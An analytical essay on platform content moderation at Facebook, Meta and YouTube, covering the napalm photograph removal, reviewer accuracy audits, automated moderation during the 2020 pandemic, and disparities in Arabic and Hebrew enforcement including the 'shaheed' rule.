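In September 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted a set of influential war photographs on Facebook. One was Nick Ut's Pulitzer Prize-winning *The Terror of War*, which shows children running from a napalm attack in Vietnam in 1972. The girl at its centre, nine-year-old Kim Phuc, is naked and badly burned. Facebook deleted the photograph and suspended Egeland's account, then deleted it again when the newspaper Aftenposten and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it in protest.

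A person had flagged the post and another person had deleted it, according to Texas Public Radio's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016), though much of the press coverage treated the removal as thoughtless or even automatic. Two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, as Toh reported in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (2016). The trainers' reasons were that it showed a naked child, in distress, who had not consented to being photographed. They knew that the photograph was historically important but told reviewers to delete it anyway. Gillespie concludes that the removal was not an error, because Facebook had a specific policy on this image.

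The reviewer had therefore done the job correctly, and the rule was at fault. Facebook already made exceptions for nudity in art, breastfeeding and educational content, according to AFP (2016), but its trainers evidently did not think any of these covered the photograph. One of the versions of the rulebook leaked in 2012 also allowed no news exception for graphic images. Since reviewers at that time had to send child nudity to a supervisor, someone more senior may well have considered the photograph before it became training material. If so, the tiers of review worked as Facebook intended, and they turned one bad decision into an instruction for every reviewer.

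Facebook at first defended the removal, saying that it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one case and not in others. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because a reviewer in Hyderabad can recognise a naked child in any photograph but can't be expected to know which photographs matter to the history of Norway, Vietnam and every other country. An exception for historic images would also have let people who share pictures of abused children argue that it covered their pictures.

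Professional editors had also found the photograph difficult. In 1972 an editor at the Associated Press rejected it because of the girl's nudity. Horst Faas, who ran the photo department, argued by telex with the New York office that it deserved an exception, and they agreed to send it out without a close-up of the girl alone. These editors also had a rule against nudity, but unlike Facebook's reviewer, they had time to discuss whether to follow it and the authority to make an exception.

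Facebook's executives reversed the removal the day after defending it. In a new statement, quoted in *Sheryl Sandberg Apologizes for Facebook’s Removal of ‘Napalm Girl’ Photo* (Zillman, 2016), the company said that the picture's "status as an iconic image of historical importance" outweighed the value of removing it. Once the executives had thought about the case, their own reasons favoured leaving the picture up. The system had therefore failed to meet the tracking condition in this case, which is that its decisions should respond to the reasons of those directing it.

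It had probably been failing for years. Drawing on an exchange with Willner, Klonick estimates that Facebook had already removed the photograph thousands of times. To Klonick's knowledge, none of the earlier users was a famous author, a newspaper editor or a head of government, and Facebook never restored their posts. They also could not appeal, because Facebook then heard appeals about whole profiles and pages but not about single posts. If they had been able to, thousands of complaints about one image might have reached the policy team long before a prime minister did.

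### Marking reviewers against the rules

Barrett reports that Facebook generally set its contractors' sites a goal of 98% accuracy, and that quality auditors also judged each reviewer's decisions. Reviewers had to choose the right reason for a decision from a long menu, and correctly deleting a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Gray and another Dublin reviewer, Sean Burke, said they were told they had lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

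Accuracy here means agreement with an auditor's reading of the rules. A low score might mean that the reviewer was careless, that the auditor was wrong, or that the rule didn't settle the case. Gray once deleted an image of a baby lying limp with an adult's foot pressing on its chest, believing that it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, restored the image and recorded an error. They disagreed about whether the baby was dead, and a more detailed rule would not have settled that.

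Reviewers could dispute the errors recorded against them, which they called getting their points back. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a site in Tampa, Florida, estimated that about two-thirds of the errors on his record were overturned. If that was typical, the original scores were a poor measure of reviewers' ability. These accounts come from former workers, several of whom were suing or considering it. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors' sites typically ran smoothly.

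This method could not have found the fault in the napalm rule, even with a perfect auditor. A reviewer who deleted the photograph, as trained, would have been marked correct, while one who recognised it and left it up would have lost a point. Thousands of removals would have raised the accuracy figure, and the reviewers penalised would have been those whose judgment could have exposed the problem. To test the rule itself, someone would have had to check whether decisions that followed it exactly produced the results that the people who wrote it wanted.

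Meta has since drawn a similar distinction on a page about reviewing its enforcement failures. It says it works with outside experts to rewrite problematic public rules, and fixes gaps in its internal guidance by updating documents and training reviewers.

### Three million items a day

Barrett's figures show how quickly Facebook hired reviewers and how many users each still had to cover.

| Year | Users | Reviewers | Users per reviewer |
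|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | more than 1 billion | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | about 378,000 |
| 2020 | 2.5 billion | 15,000 | about 167,000 |

The 15,000 reviewers in 2020 also covered Instagram, and contractors employed the overwhelming majority of them. (Meta moved to replace this workforce with AI in 2026.) Users and software were reporting more than three million items on Facebook every day. Zuckerberg had conceded in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. Barrett multiplied the two figures to get 300,000 mistakes a day.

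This estimate is rough because it applies an error rate from 2018 to the volume of 2020 and assumes that a person reviewed every item. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the audits. At the 98% goal, reviewers would have made 60,000 mistakes a day, and a reviewer who scored in the mid-90s missed the goal but did better than Zuckerberg's figure for the company. Either the audits and Zuckerberg's estimate measured different things, or many sites fell far below their target.

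The reviewers who talked to Barrett blamed many mistakes on speed. Gray remembered being required to average 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas and reviewers could take as long as they needed. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, first worked in Facebook's own Dublin building. The target there was 60 to 80 items a day, and Facebook's regional experts were available to help. After a move to the contractor's building, the target rose to 350, and Zaicev said the new supervisors did not know the local slurs or terrorist groups.

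The work also harmed some moderators. Gray and Burke both said doctors had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a claim on behalf of more than 10,000 American moderators. Barrett found anecdotal evidence that moderators rarely stayed longer than a year or two, so many would have left just as they were becoming good at the job.

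Barrett mainly recommended that Facebook employ its moderators directly and double their number. This could plausibly reduce the many mistakes caused by haste, inexperience and poor supervision. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 moderation decisions that readers thought broke its own rules, and Facebook admitted to mistakes in 22. Readers had picked the cases, so they are weak evidence of the overall error rate. But better working conditions would not have saved the napalm photograph, because an unhurried, well-paid employee with the same training would also have deleted it.

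### Who kept the discretion

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, said in 2016 that people made nearly all removals other than spam because software couldn't tell a slur in an attack from the same slur in a rap song. "Context is everything", Texas Public Radio quotes her as saying. But she also told Barrett that the detailed rules were meant to leave reviewers as little discretion as possible. Gillespie adds that reviewers usually saw a post without the conversation around it or the user's earlier posts, so they lacked much of the context they were employed to judge. Formally this was still decision-level direction, but it left little room for human judgment.

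Written rules let reviewers who had never met, in countries with very different customs, reach the same decision, and Facebook could trace that decision to a particular rule and the people who had written it. Under the gut-feeling standard, the only explanation for a removal was that the content had made a moderator feel bad. But outsiders could trace very little, because they saw the guidelines only when someone leaked them. Using contractors made it even less clear who was responsible. Arun Chandra, the vice president in charge of outsourced work, told Barrett that Facebook did not run reviewers' day-to-day activities. A contractor's auditors might interpret a rule without knowing its purpose, and the people who wrote it might not know how it was being interpreted.

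Facebook's executives kept the discretion that its reviewers had lost. At least five of them regularly decided controversial cases, according to Toh. In 2016 some employees wanted to remove posts by Donald Trump as hate speech, including a call to ban Muslim immigration. Zuckerberg refused because removing them would mean censoring a presidential candidate, AFP reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

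That October, Facebook announced that it would allow more posts that were newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if they broke its rules. This exception would cover the napalm photograph. But "newsworthy" is a standard, like the ones Willner had spent 2009 replacing, and a reviewer with less than a minute per post could hardly apply it consistently. The exception was therefore likely to help most when a post had already caught an executive's attention. A prime minister or a presidential candidate could get that attention much more easily than the thousands of people whose posts of the same photograph Facebook had already removed.

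## Spring 2020, when automation replaced reviewers overnight

In mid-March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook began sending home all the contract workers who reviewed its content, and YouTube cut staffing at its review sites. Many of them could not do the job from home. Zuckerberg explained on a press call that reviewers of the most distressing material relied on counselling and compulsory breaks at the office, and that some of the material contained private data (Facebook, 2020). Within days, software was making many decisions that people used to make, while most of the written rules stayed the same.

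The months before and after therefore form a natural experiment in what reviewers contribute, though a messy one, because other things changed at the same time. People in lockdown used the services far more, and calls on WhatsApp and Messenger more than doubled. Both companies introduced rules against false claims about the virus, and Facebook was extending its classifiers to more languages. The classifiers of 2020 were also much cruder than the models platforms use today, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

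### YouTube chooses to remove too much

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged possible violations and reviewers checked them. Every quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos that broke no rule, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When it had fewer reviewers during the pandemic, the company let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

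Every platform has to choose which kinds of error to risk, but few had announced their choice so openly. Douek thinks this choice was unusually easy, because platforms that moderated much less would quickly have filled with spam and dangerous misinformation.

YouTube's staff accepted lower accuracy on some subjects, such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The extra removals included some dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. Staff also limited the harm that mistakes did to users. A removal can bring a strike, a penalty that may eventually lead to the loss of the user's channel, so YouTube now set a higher threshold for strikes than for removals. If no person had reviewed a video, YouTube withheld the strike unless it was very confident of the violation.

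YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video. WARC, a marketing research company, put the first-quarter figure about two million below normal, so the increase over a normal quarter was closer to 40% than to the near-doubling reported in headlines.

Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts the number of reinstated videos at 161,000. About half of the appeals succeeded, up from a quarter three months earlier.

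The reversal rate alone can't show how many removals were wrong. But it can show how much the errors grew, provided that the share of wronged users who appeal (*w*) and the share of rule-breakers who do (*g*) kept the same ratio. If *R* is the reversal rate and *e* is again the share of removals that were wrong, rearranging the earlier formula gives

*e* / (1 − *e*) = (*g* / *w*) × *R* / (1 − *R*).

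When *R* rose from 25% to 50%, the last term rose from one third to one, so the number of wrongful removals for each correct one tripled, whatever the values of *g* and *w*.

The actual number of mistakes still depends on those values, as two hypothetical cases show.

| Assumption about appeals | Wrongful removals, first quarter | Wrongful removals, second quarter | Increase in correct removals |
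|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wronged users appeal as often as rule-breakers | 1.5 million | 5.7 million | 1.1 million |
| Wronged users appeal five times as often | 0.4 million | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |

In both cases, YouTube removed more harmful videos and more harmless ones. The calculation could be misleading if withholding strikes changed who appealed. Rule-breakers who received no strike had less reason to contest a removal, and if fewer of them appealed, the reversal rate would have risen even if accuracy had not changed.

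In September YouTube went back to using more human moderators. The Financial Times, in an article excerpted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the machines had proved "overzealous censors". Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users by using machines that "couldn't be as precise as humans" (quoted in Tubefilter). He thought trained people mattered most for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

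YouTube's managers had asked for more removals, accepting that there would be more mistakes, and both increased. They had also kept appeals open and assigned extra staff to them, so they could see the mistakes rising. Policy-level direction worked fairly well here, although it didn't help people whose harmless videos stayed down because they didn't appeal.

### What fell at Facebook and Instagram

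Facebook was slower to warn its users. In a running log of its pandemic measures, Facebook (2020) told users on 16 March that it did not expect them to notice much difference. Three days later, it said it would make more mistakes, never get to some user reports, and probably not review removed posts a second time.

Facebook was moving the review of the gravest subjects (suicide and self-injury, child exploitation, and terrorism) from contractors to its own employees. Zuckerberg wanted more people than usual working on suicide prevention because he feared that isolation would make depression worse. He expected the company to be less effective at moderating content that posed less imminent harm.

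By contrast, Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that this was because Facebook had fewer reviewers (Rosen, 2020). His August and November reports give the main figures, shown here as Facebook first published them for each quarter of 2020.

| Items acted on | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
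|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
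| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

On Facebook itself, removals of suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) noted that the figure had been 5 million at the end of 2019. Most of the decline therefore came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at work for all but the last two weeks, which makes the second-quarter drop weaker evidence that losing reviewers reduced removals.

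The Instagram figures are more convincing. They fell by 79% when the reviewers left and recovered as some returned, which a long-term trend can't easily explain. But the published numbers exaggerate the fall. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company had removed some suicide and self-injury posts but filed them under violent and graphic content, and later moved them to the right category. Facebook also widened its rule on graphic suicide content in the third quarter, which probably made the recovery look larger.

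Some of the lost removals may have been automated. Reviewers decided cases about suicide and child exploitation, and Rosen explained that they also helped improve the technology that removes identical and near-identical copies. With fewer reviewers, fewer new images would have entered the matching bank.

Rosen said that Facebook had dealt with the most harmful posts first. That may be true, but he gave no breakdown by severity. Facebook's prevalence data also can't show how much more of this material people saw. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) estimated only that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views, and the true figure could have risen severalfold and stayed below 0.05%.

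Still, Zuckerberg had wanted this category to be among the best protected. He had clear reasons and the authority to act on them, but he did not have enough people who could do the work, because the employees he assigned to the category evidently could not replace the missing contractors.

Rosen attributed the rise in hate speech removals to improved detection in English and wider use of automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Facebook had changed the classifiers and the workforce together, so nobody can use these totals to separate the two effects or to conclude that software did better without people. The totals also don't show how many of the additional removals were correct.

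### Mistakes that users could not appeal

YouTube's reversal rate was at least a sign that something was going wrong. At Facebook, appeals fell almost to zero in every category because the company often didn't offer them. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, and staff reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts, but the company didn't count them as appeals until 2022. Anyone relying on the published count might have thought that users had stopped objecting.

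Facebook was certainly making mistakes. Gizmodo reported that in the second quarter it restored, without an appeal, 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content and 135,000 removed as organised hate. The restored terrorism items equal about 6% of the 8.7 million removed that quarter, though some may have been removed earlier. Restorations on this scale suggest that staff found a shared cause of the errors and reversed the removals in bulk. If so, this was the kind of correction that supporters of the systems view want, and it reached users who had no way to appeal.

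Zuckerberg had expected the least trouble with terrorism. He had pointed out that, of the terrorist content Facebook removed, software found 98 or 99% before anyone saw it. Removals held up as he expected, rising from 6.3 million. But a high rate of proactive detection doesn't measure how much harmless content the software removes, so it doesn't show that software can safely decide alone.

Facebook also stopped estimating the prevalence of adult nudity and of violent and graphic content for the quarter. Rosen said the company had prioritized removing harmful posts over some measurements. With fewer people to label samples, it was harder to count mistakes as well as prevent them.

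### The ban on mask advertisements

Facebook banned advertisements and sales listings for medical face masks on 6 March, ten days before it announced that reviewers would go home. It wanted to prevent scams, false medical claims, inflated prices and hoarding while hospitals were short of masks.

By early April the ban was obstructing people trying to relieve that shortage. In *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*, Isaac reported on volunteers who sewed masks for health workers. Nicole Jochym, a medical student, ran a group called Sew Face Masks Philadelphia. Facebook's software marked some of the group's posts as violating its rules on regulated goods, and Facebook warned organisers of such groups that it might stop them from posting or delete their groups. Jochym told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that Facebook had suspended a friend who posted about 3-D printing masks to donate.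 Members began writing "m@sks" to get past the software.

People selling masks often had less difficulty. On 23 March, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified more than 130 Facebook pages offering medical masks, all found with simple searches. Quartz found advertisements with phrases as plain as "Mask" and "Shop Now".

ZestAds, a company based in Malaysia, was one persistent seller. George Michailow, the treasurer of a church in Virginia, saw two of its video advertisements on 1 April while looking for masks for older members, and spent about $347 on masks that never arrived. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Wouldn't Take Ads For Masks* describes another ZestAds advertisement, which claimed its mask was the only one in the world that gave full protection. The advertisement stayed online for almost two months, until the reporters asked about it.

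A volunteer's request for masks and a seller's advertisement may share many words and pictures. The ban was aimed at people exploiting the shortage, but the software evidently did not distinguish them from people helping to relieve it. Facebook apologised, explaining that systems it had built to stop sales of medical masks had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies". In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system failed at tracking, much like the program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

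Facebook could not have solved both problems by changing a confidence threshold. To protect the volunteers, its engineers needed to teach the software the difference between selling and donating. Stopping ZestAds required investigating the seller. Facebook had barred several of the company's accounts months earlier, but ZestAds kept creating new accounts, websites and pages, some of which falsely named unrelated American businesses as their owners. Facebook banned the whole network only after BuzzFeed News sent it a list of nearly 100 linked pages. Reviewers who judged one advertisement at a time might have caught more of its ads, but would not have uncovered the network.

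The shortage of reviewers made the original mistakes harder to correct, though it may not have caused them, since Facebook might have automated the ban anyway. A reviewer who read the 6 March announcement could have seen that it did not cover donated cloth masks, but Facebook had told users that it probably would not review their posts again. The napalm photograph was a different kind of case, because the rule itself was at fault.

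The mask rule itself soon became outdated. American officials had at first urged the public not to buy masks, but in early April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised people to wear them in public. Facebook didn't allow trade in non-medical masks, including homemade ones, until 10 June. Douek points out that this was well after many experts had recommended masks but only shortly after the World Health Organization changed its advice. For about two months, even software that enforced the ban perfectly would have blocked sales of cloth masks that American health officials wanted people to wear.

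## Arabic and Hebrew posts, where errors fell on one group

The totals that Facebook and YouTube published in 2020 were worldwide, so they couldn't show whether one group was affected by more of the mistakes than another. An acceptable average can hide a serious failure of this kind. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 of them in one dialect. If its precision is 50% in that dialect and 92% everywhere else, its overall precision is still about 91%.

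| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts in the dialect | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| All other posts | 980,000 | 78,400 | 92% |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 88,400 | about 91% |

Overall precision is an average weighted by each group's share of removals. A group that accounts for a share *s* of removals, with precision *d* points below everyone else's, lowers the overall figure by *s* × *d*. Here that is 0.02 × 42, or less than one point. An auditor who drew a random sample of 1,000 removals would find about 88 mistakes, only 10 of them in the dialect, and would probably miss the pattern without sorting the sample by dialect. Similarly, a platform could miss most of the threats written in a small language and still report good overall recall.

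### The review of May 2021

In May 2021 violence broke out after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Hamas, the armed Islamist group that governed Gaza, fired rockets at Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing. The Oversight Board then recommended an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

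Meta commissioned *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and network of member companies. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by Meta's decisions, looked at individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on decisions by reviewers and by software.

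BSR had no "ground truth" to compare these decisions with. Meta estimated the prevalence of violations for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, but not for Israel or the Palestinian territories. So although BSR could identify mistakes in both directions, it could not determine how many posts Meta should have removed. It also judged the internal data too weak to publish in detail, so outsiders can't check how large the differences were.

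Allowing for the number of speakers, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. In Hebrew, the more common error was leaving violations up. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence. But Meta also wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and left up some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis.

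BSR had no data on whether Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules more often. A difference in violation rates could help explain the difference in detection rates, since software should find more violations where there are more. It would explain the wrongful removals less well, because those posts broke no rule, although people living through a war may write more posts that come close to breaking one.

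BSR found no evidence that anyone at Meta meant to treat Palestinians worse. It did find what it called unintentional bias, meaning that policies which looked neutral, or which Meta had adopted to comply with the law, affected some people differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the report but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". The interviews and case files that BSR saw are better evidence of motive than the pattern of removals, though critics may reasonably doubt them because Meta chose what to show BSR. The report gave Meta's managers a written account of the disparity in September 2022, so they could no longer call it unforeseen after that.

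### Dialects, classifiers and a blocked hashtag

Spoken Arabic varies a great deal between countries, and BSR suspected that Meta was sending Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Their mistakes would also have affected the classifiers, which are trained on reviewers' decisions. Most Hebrew speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand both the language and the events. Hebrew posts therefore got better human review than Arabic posts, and they also got less automated detection.

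BSR offered these as likely causes for Meta to investigate. An older figure suggests the software problem was serious. According to an internal Facebook document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, algorithms for finding terrorist content in Arabic misclassified content 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. If this means that 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless, their precision was 23%.

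The number of cases also rose as much as tenfold on the worst days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

One of the most damaging mistakes was in a list of blocked hashtags. An employee of one of Meta's contractors was updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa. Instagram and Facebook then stopped showing the hashtag in search results. People were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve such additions and that someone check their quality.

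Some of the disparity came from the rules themselves. Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy bans terrorist groups and certain others from its services, and at the time it also banned praising them. Meta's list of these groups draws on US government lists, which BSR described as focusing disproportionately on Muslims. The policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. A Gaza resident who thanked the local authorities for mending a road could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who praised a mayor was very unlikely to.

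Penalties under this policy were especially severe. A wrongful removal could leave a strike on the user's account, and accumulated strikes made posts harder to find. Meta cancelled the strike if the user appealed and won, but wronged users who hadn't appealed still had their strikes when BSR finished its review.

### The rule on "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for soldiers, victims of terrorism and those who die in accidents, and some parents give it to their children as a name. Meta's staff decided that calling a person on the company's confidential list "shaheed" always counted as praise, and told reviewers to remove posts that did so. They allowed the word for anyone else.

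The policy normally let users report on listed people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. None of these exceptions applied to "shaheed", and each removal brought a severe strike. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* gives examples of posts the rule would remove. In one, a resident complains about the condition of a road named after a listed person, and the name includes the honorific. In another, a human rights defender reports that a state has summarily executed a listed person.

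Meta gave no count of the removals, but when it asked the Board for advice, Meta (2023) estimated that "shaheed" caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It acknowledged in a footnote that staff had run no statistical analysis and were relying on feedback from policy experts and reviewers. Meta had better evidence for a narrower claim, that the word was the largest single category of removals under the dangerous organisations policy in content reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022.

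Meta's staff had known for years that the rule removed harmless posts. They reviewed it in 2020, consulted 44 outside experts and groups, and devised two alternatives, but adopted neither. One would have allowed the word in news reports, academic debate and similar contexts, as long as the post contained no other praise and no signal of violence. Reviewers would have had to establish the context of every post, which Meta expected to require more human review and produce more mistakes. The other would have left a post up unless it contained further praise or one of six signals of violence. This was easier to apply because a reviewer can see a signal such as a picture of a weapon.

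In March 2024 the Board recommended a version of the simpler alternative that kept three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, and a reference to an attack that Meta had designated as a violent event. The Board said Meta should leave up news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation even when a signal was present.

The Board had delayed its opinion to see whether its proposals would hold up after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Researchers working for it examined more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. The researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. But Meta told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used the word during the crisis.

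A minority of the Board disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others thought that, without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. CyberWell's *Shaheed* also objected that a looser rule would let prohibited content stay online. The majority replied that Meta would still remove glorification, support and incitement under its other rules. Neither side could cite research that measured how much violence the ban prevented.

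Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* reports that staff tested draft guidance on real posts from the markets where the word was most relevant. They concluded that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and Meta then accepted the proposal in full on 2 July 2024. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the new policy as effectively ending the blanket ban.

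The Board's data team later measured the effect. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Fewer removals by Meta would explain a rise, but the count also includes posts that the old rule allowed, and news from the region could have increased it too. The count excludes posts with fewer views, where most removals of ordinary users' posts would have occurred. It also doesn't show how many of the additional posts glorified violence, as the minority had feared they would.

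### A lower threshold for one place

The attack of 7 October 2023 killed an estimated 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. Hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* that managers made the automatic filters stricter. When hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta tightened the filters again, but only for those territories.

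Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the Journal's figures. Meta first lowered the threshold in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a comment that barely reached the old threshold had a one-in-five chance of being harmless. At the new Palestinian threshold, the chance was three in four. (The error rate across all suppressed comments would have been lower, since many would have scored well above the minimum.)

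A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. There is a reasonable statistical argument for this. A classifier's score depends partly on how common violations were in its training data. Suppose the ratio of violations to harmless comments in one place is three times the ratio in that data, and the comments are otherwise similar. A comment that scores 25%, which means odds of one to three, would then have even odds of breaking the rules.

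But a classifier that makes errors on Palestinian Arabic will also give high scores to harmless comments, and BSR had warned Meta a year earlier that this was likely. To find out which effect was larger, staff would have needed a sample of comments from the territories, labelled by people who knew the dialect.

Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, Meta would have had to choose between tolerating the same amount of visible hate everywhere and applying the same threshold to everyone. Its managers chose the first, accepting that Instagram might suppress a harmless comment from Ramallah and leave up one from Tel Aviv with the same score. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally, and employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff.

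The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages in which an engineer who worked on the change worried that it could introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". It said it had since reversed the measures it introduced at the start of the war, but did not say when.

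Managers at Meta could therefore learn who had ordered the change and what it was meant to do, but a Palestinian whose comment disappeared could not. Meta had announced on 13 October that it was temporarily lowering some thresholds, but the public learned of the separate Palestinian threshold from the Journal's report eight days later. The lower thresholds for graphic violence, by contrast, applied to posts from both Israel and Gaza in every language. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta had not raised them again by 11 December.

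### What appeals could have revealed

The "shaheed" rule removed harmless posts even when reviewers followed it exactly. An appeal was unlikely to help the resident who complained about the road, because a second reviewer would have had to apply the same rule. As with the napalm photograph, such removals would have counted as correct, and a low reversal rate would have looked like good moderation. Appeals could have exposed the problem with the rule only if someone who could change it had read what the users wrote.

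Individual appeals are much better at finding mistakes in applying a sound rule. If a reviewer mistakes an ordinary Palestinian phrase for a threat, a colleague who knows the dialect can correct the decision. BSR credited Meta with overturning errors this way in 2021. But if the appeal goes to another reviewer who doesn't know the dialect, that reviewer may repeat the mistake. Users had no removal to appeal when the hashtag was blocked. They discovered the block by searching, and Meta began to investigate after they reported it.

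Appeals could reveal almost nothing about the Palestinian threshold unless Meta compared appeals from different places. A user who won would learn that one comment was harmless, but not that Instagram would have left it up if it had come from somewhere else. The user would learn even that only if Meta reviewed the appeal properly, which it did not do for the Al-Shifa Hospital video. Meta later told the Oversight Board that it could not say for certain that the video broke the rule.

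Many people could not appeal. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented 1,050 cases of suppressed content from October and November 2023. In more than 300 of them, users showed that the appeal mechanism had not worked. Meta also told the organisation that users outside the European Union could not appeal when it demoted their posts.

All but one of the 1,050 cases Human Rights Watch collected involved support for Palestinians. It had asked for examples from any viewpoint, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, but people chose whether to respond, and most of the content was in English. The organisation warns that the cases may not be representative. They show that Meta wrongly removed many posts, but not how often it made the same mistake with pro-Israeli posts.

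Outsiders can sometimes find a disparity by comparing groups. The BBC measured engagement, such as comments and shares, on the Facebook pages of news organisations in the year before and the year after the Hamas attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian organisations and rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones. It also rose by almost 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so language alone can't explain the decline. Meta replied that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. The comparison can't rule this out or separate the effects of strikes, thresholds and changes in readers' interests. Meta's staff could investigate these explanations, because they have the records of what its systems did to each page.

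### Language coverage and error rates since 2022

Meta introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech after BSR's review, but its staff still measured moderation in Arabic and Hebrew differently. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that Meta routinely scored the precision of its moderation in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai. Internal documents described such scoring as "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. A former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta said it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking auditors.

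The former employee thought this difference could lead Meta to remove too much in Arabic. That doesn't follow from the documents, since better measurement should help staff correct mistakes in Arabic. But without comparable scores for both languages, Meta would struggle to tell whether it had narrowed the gap that BSR found.

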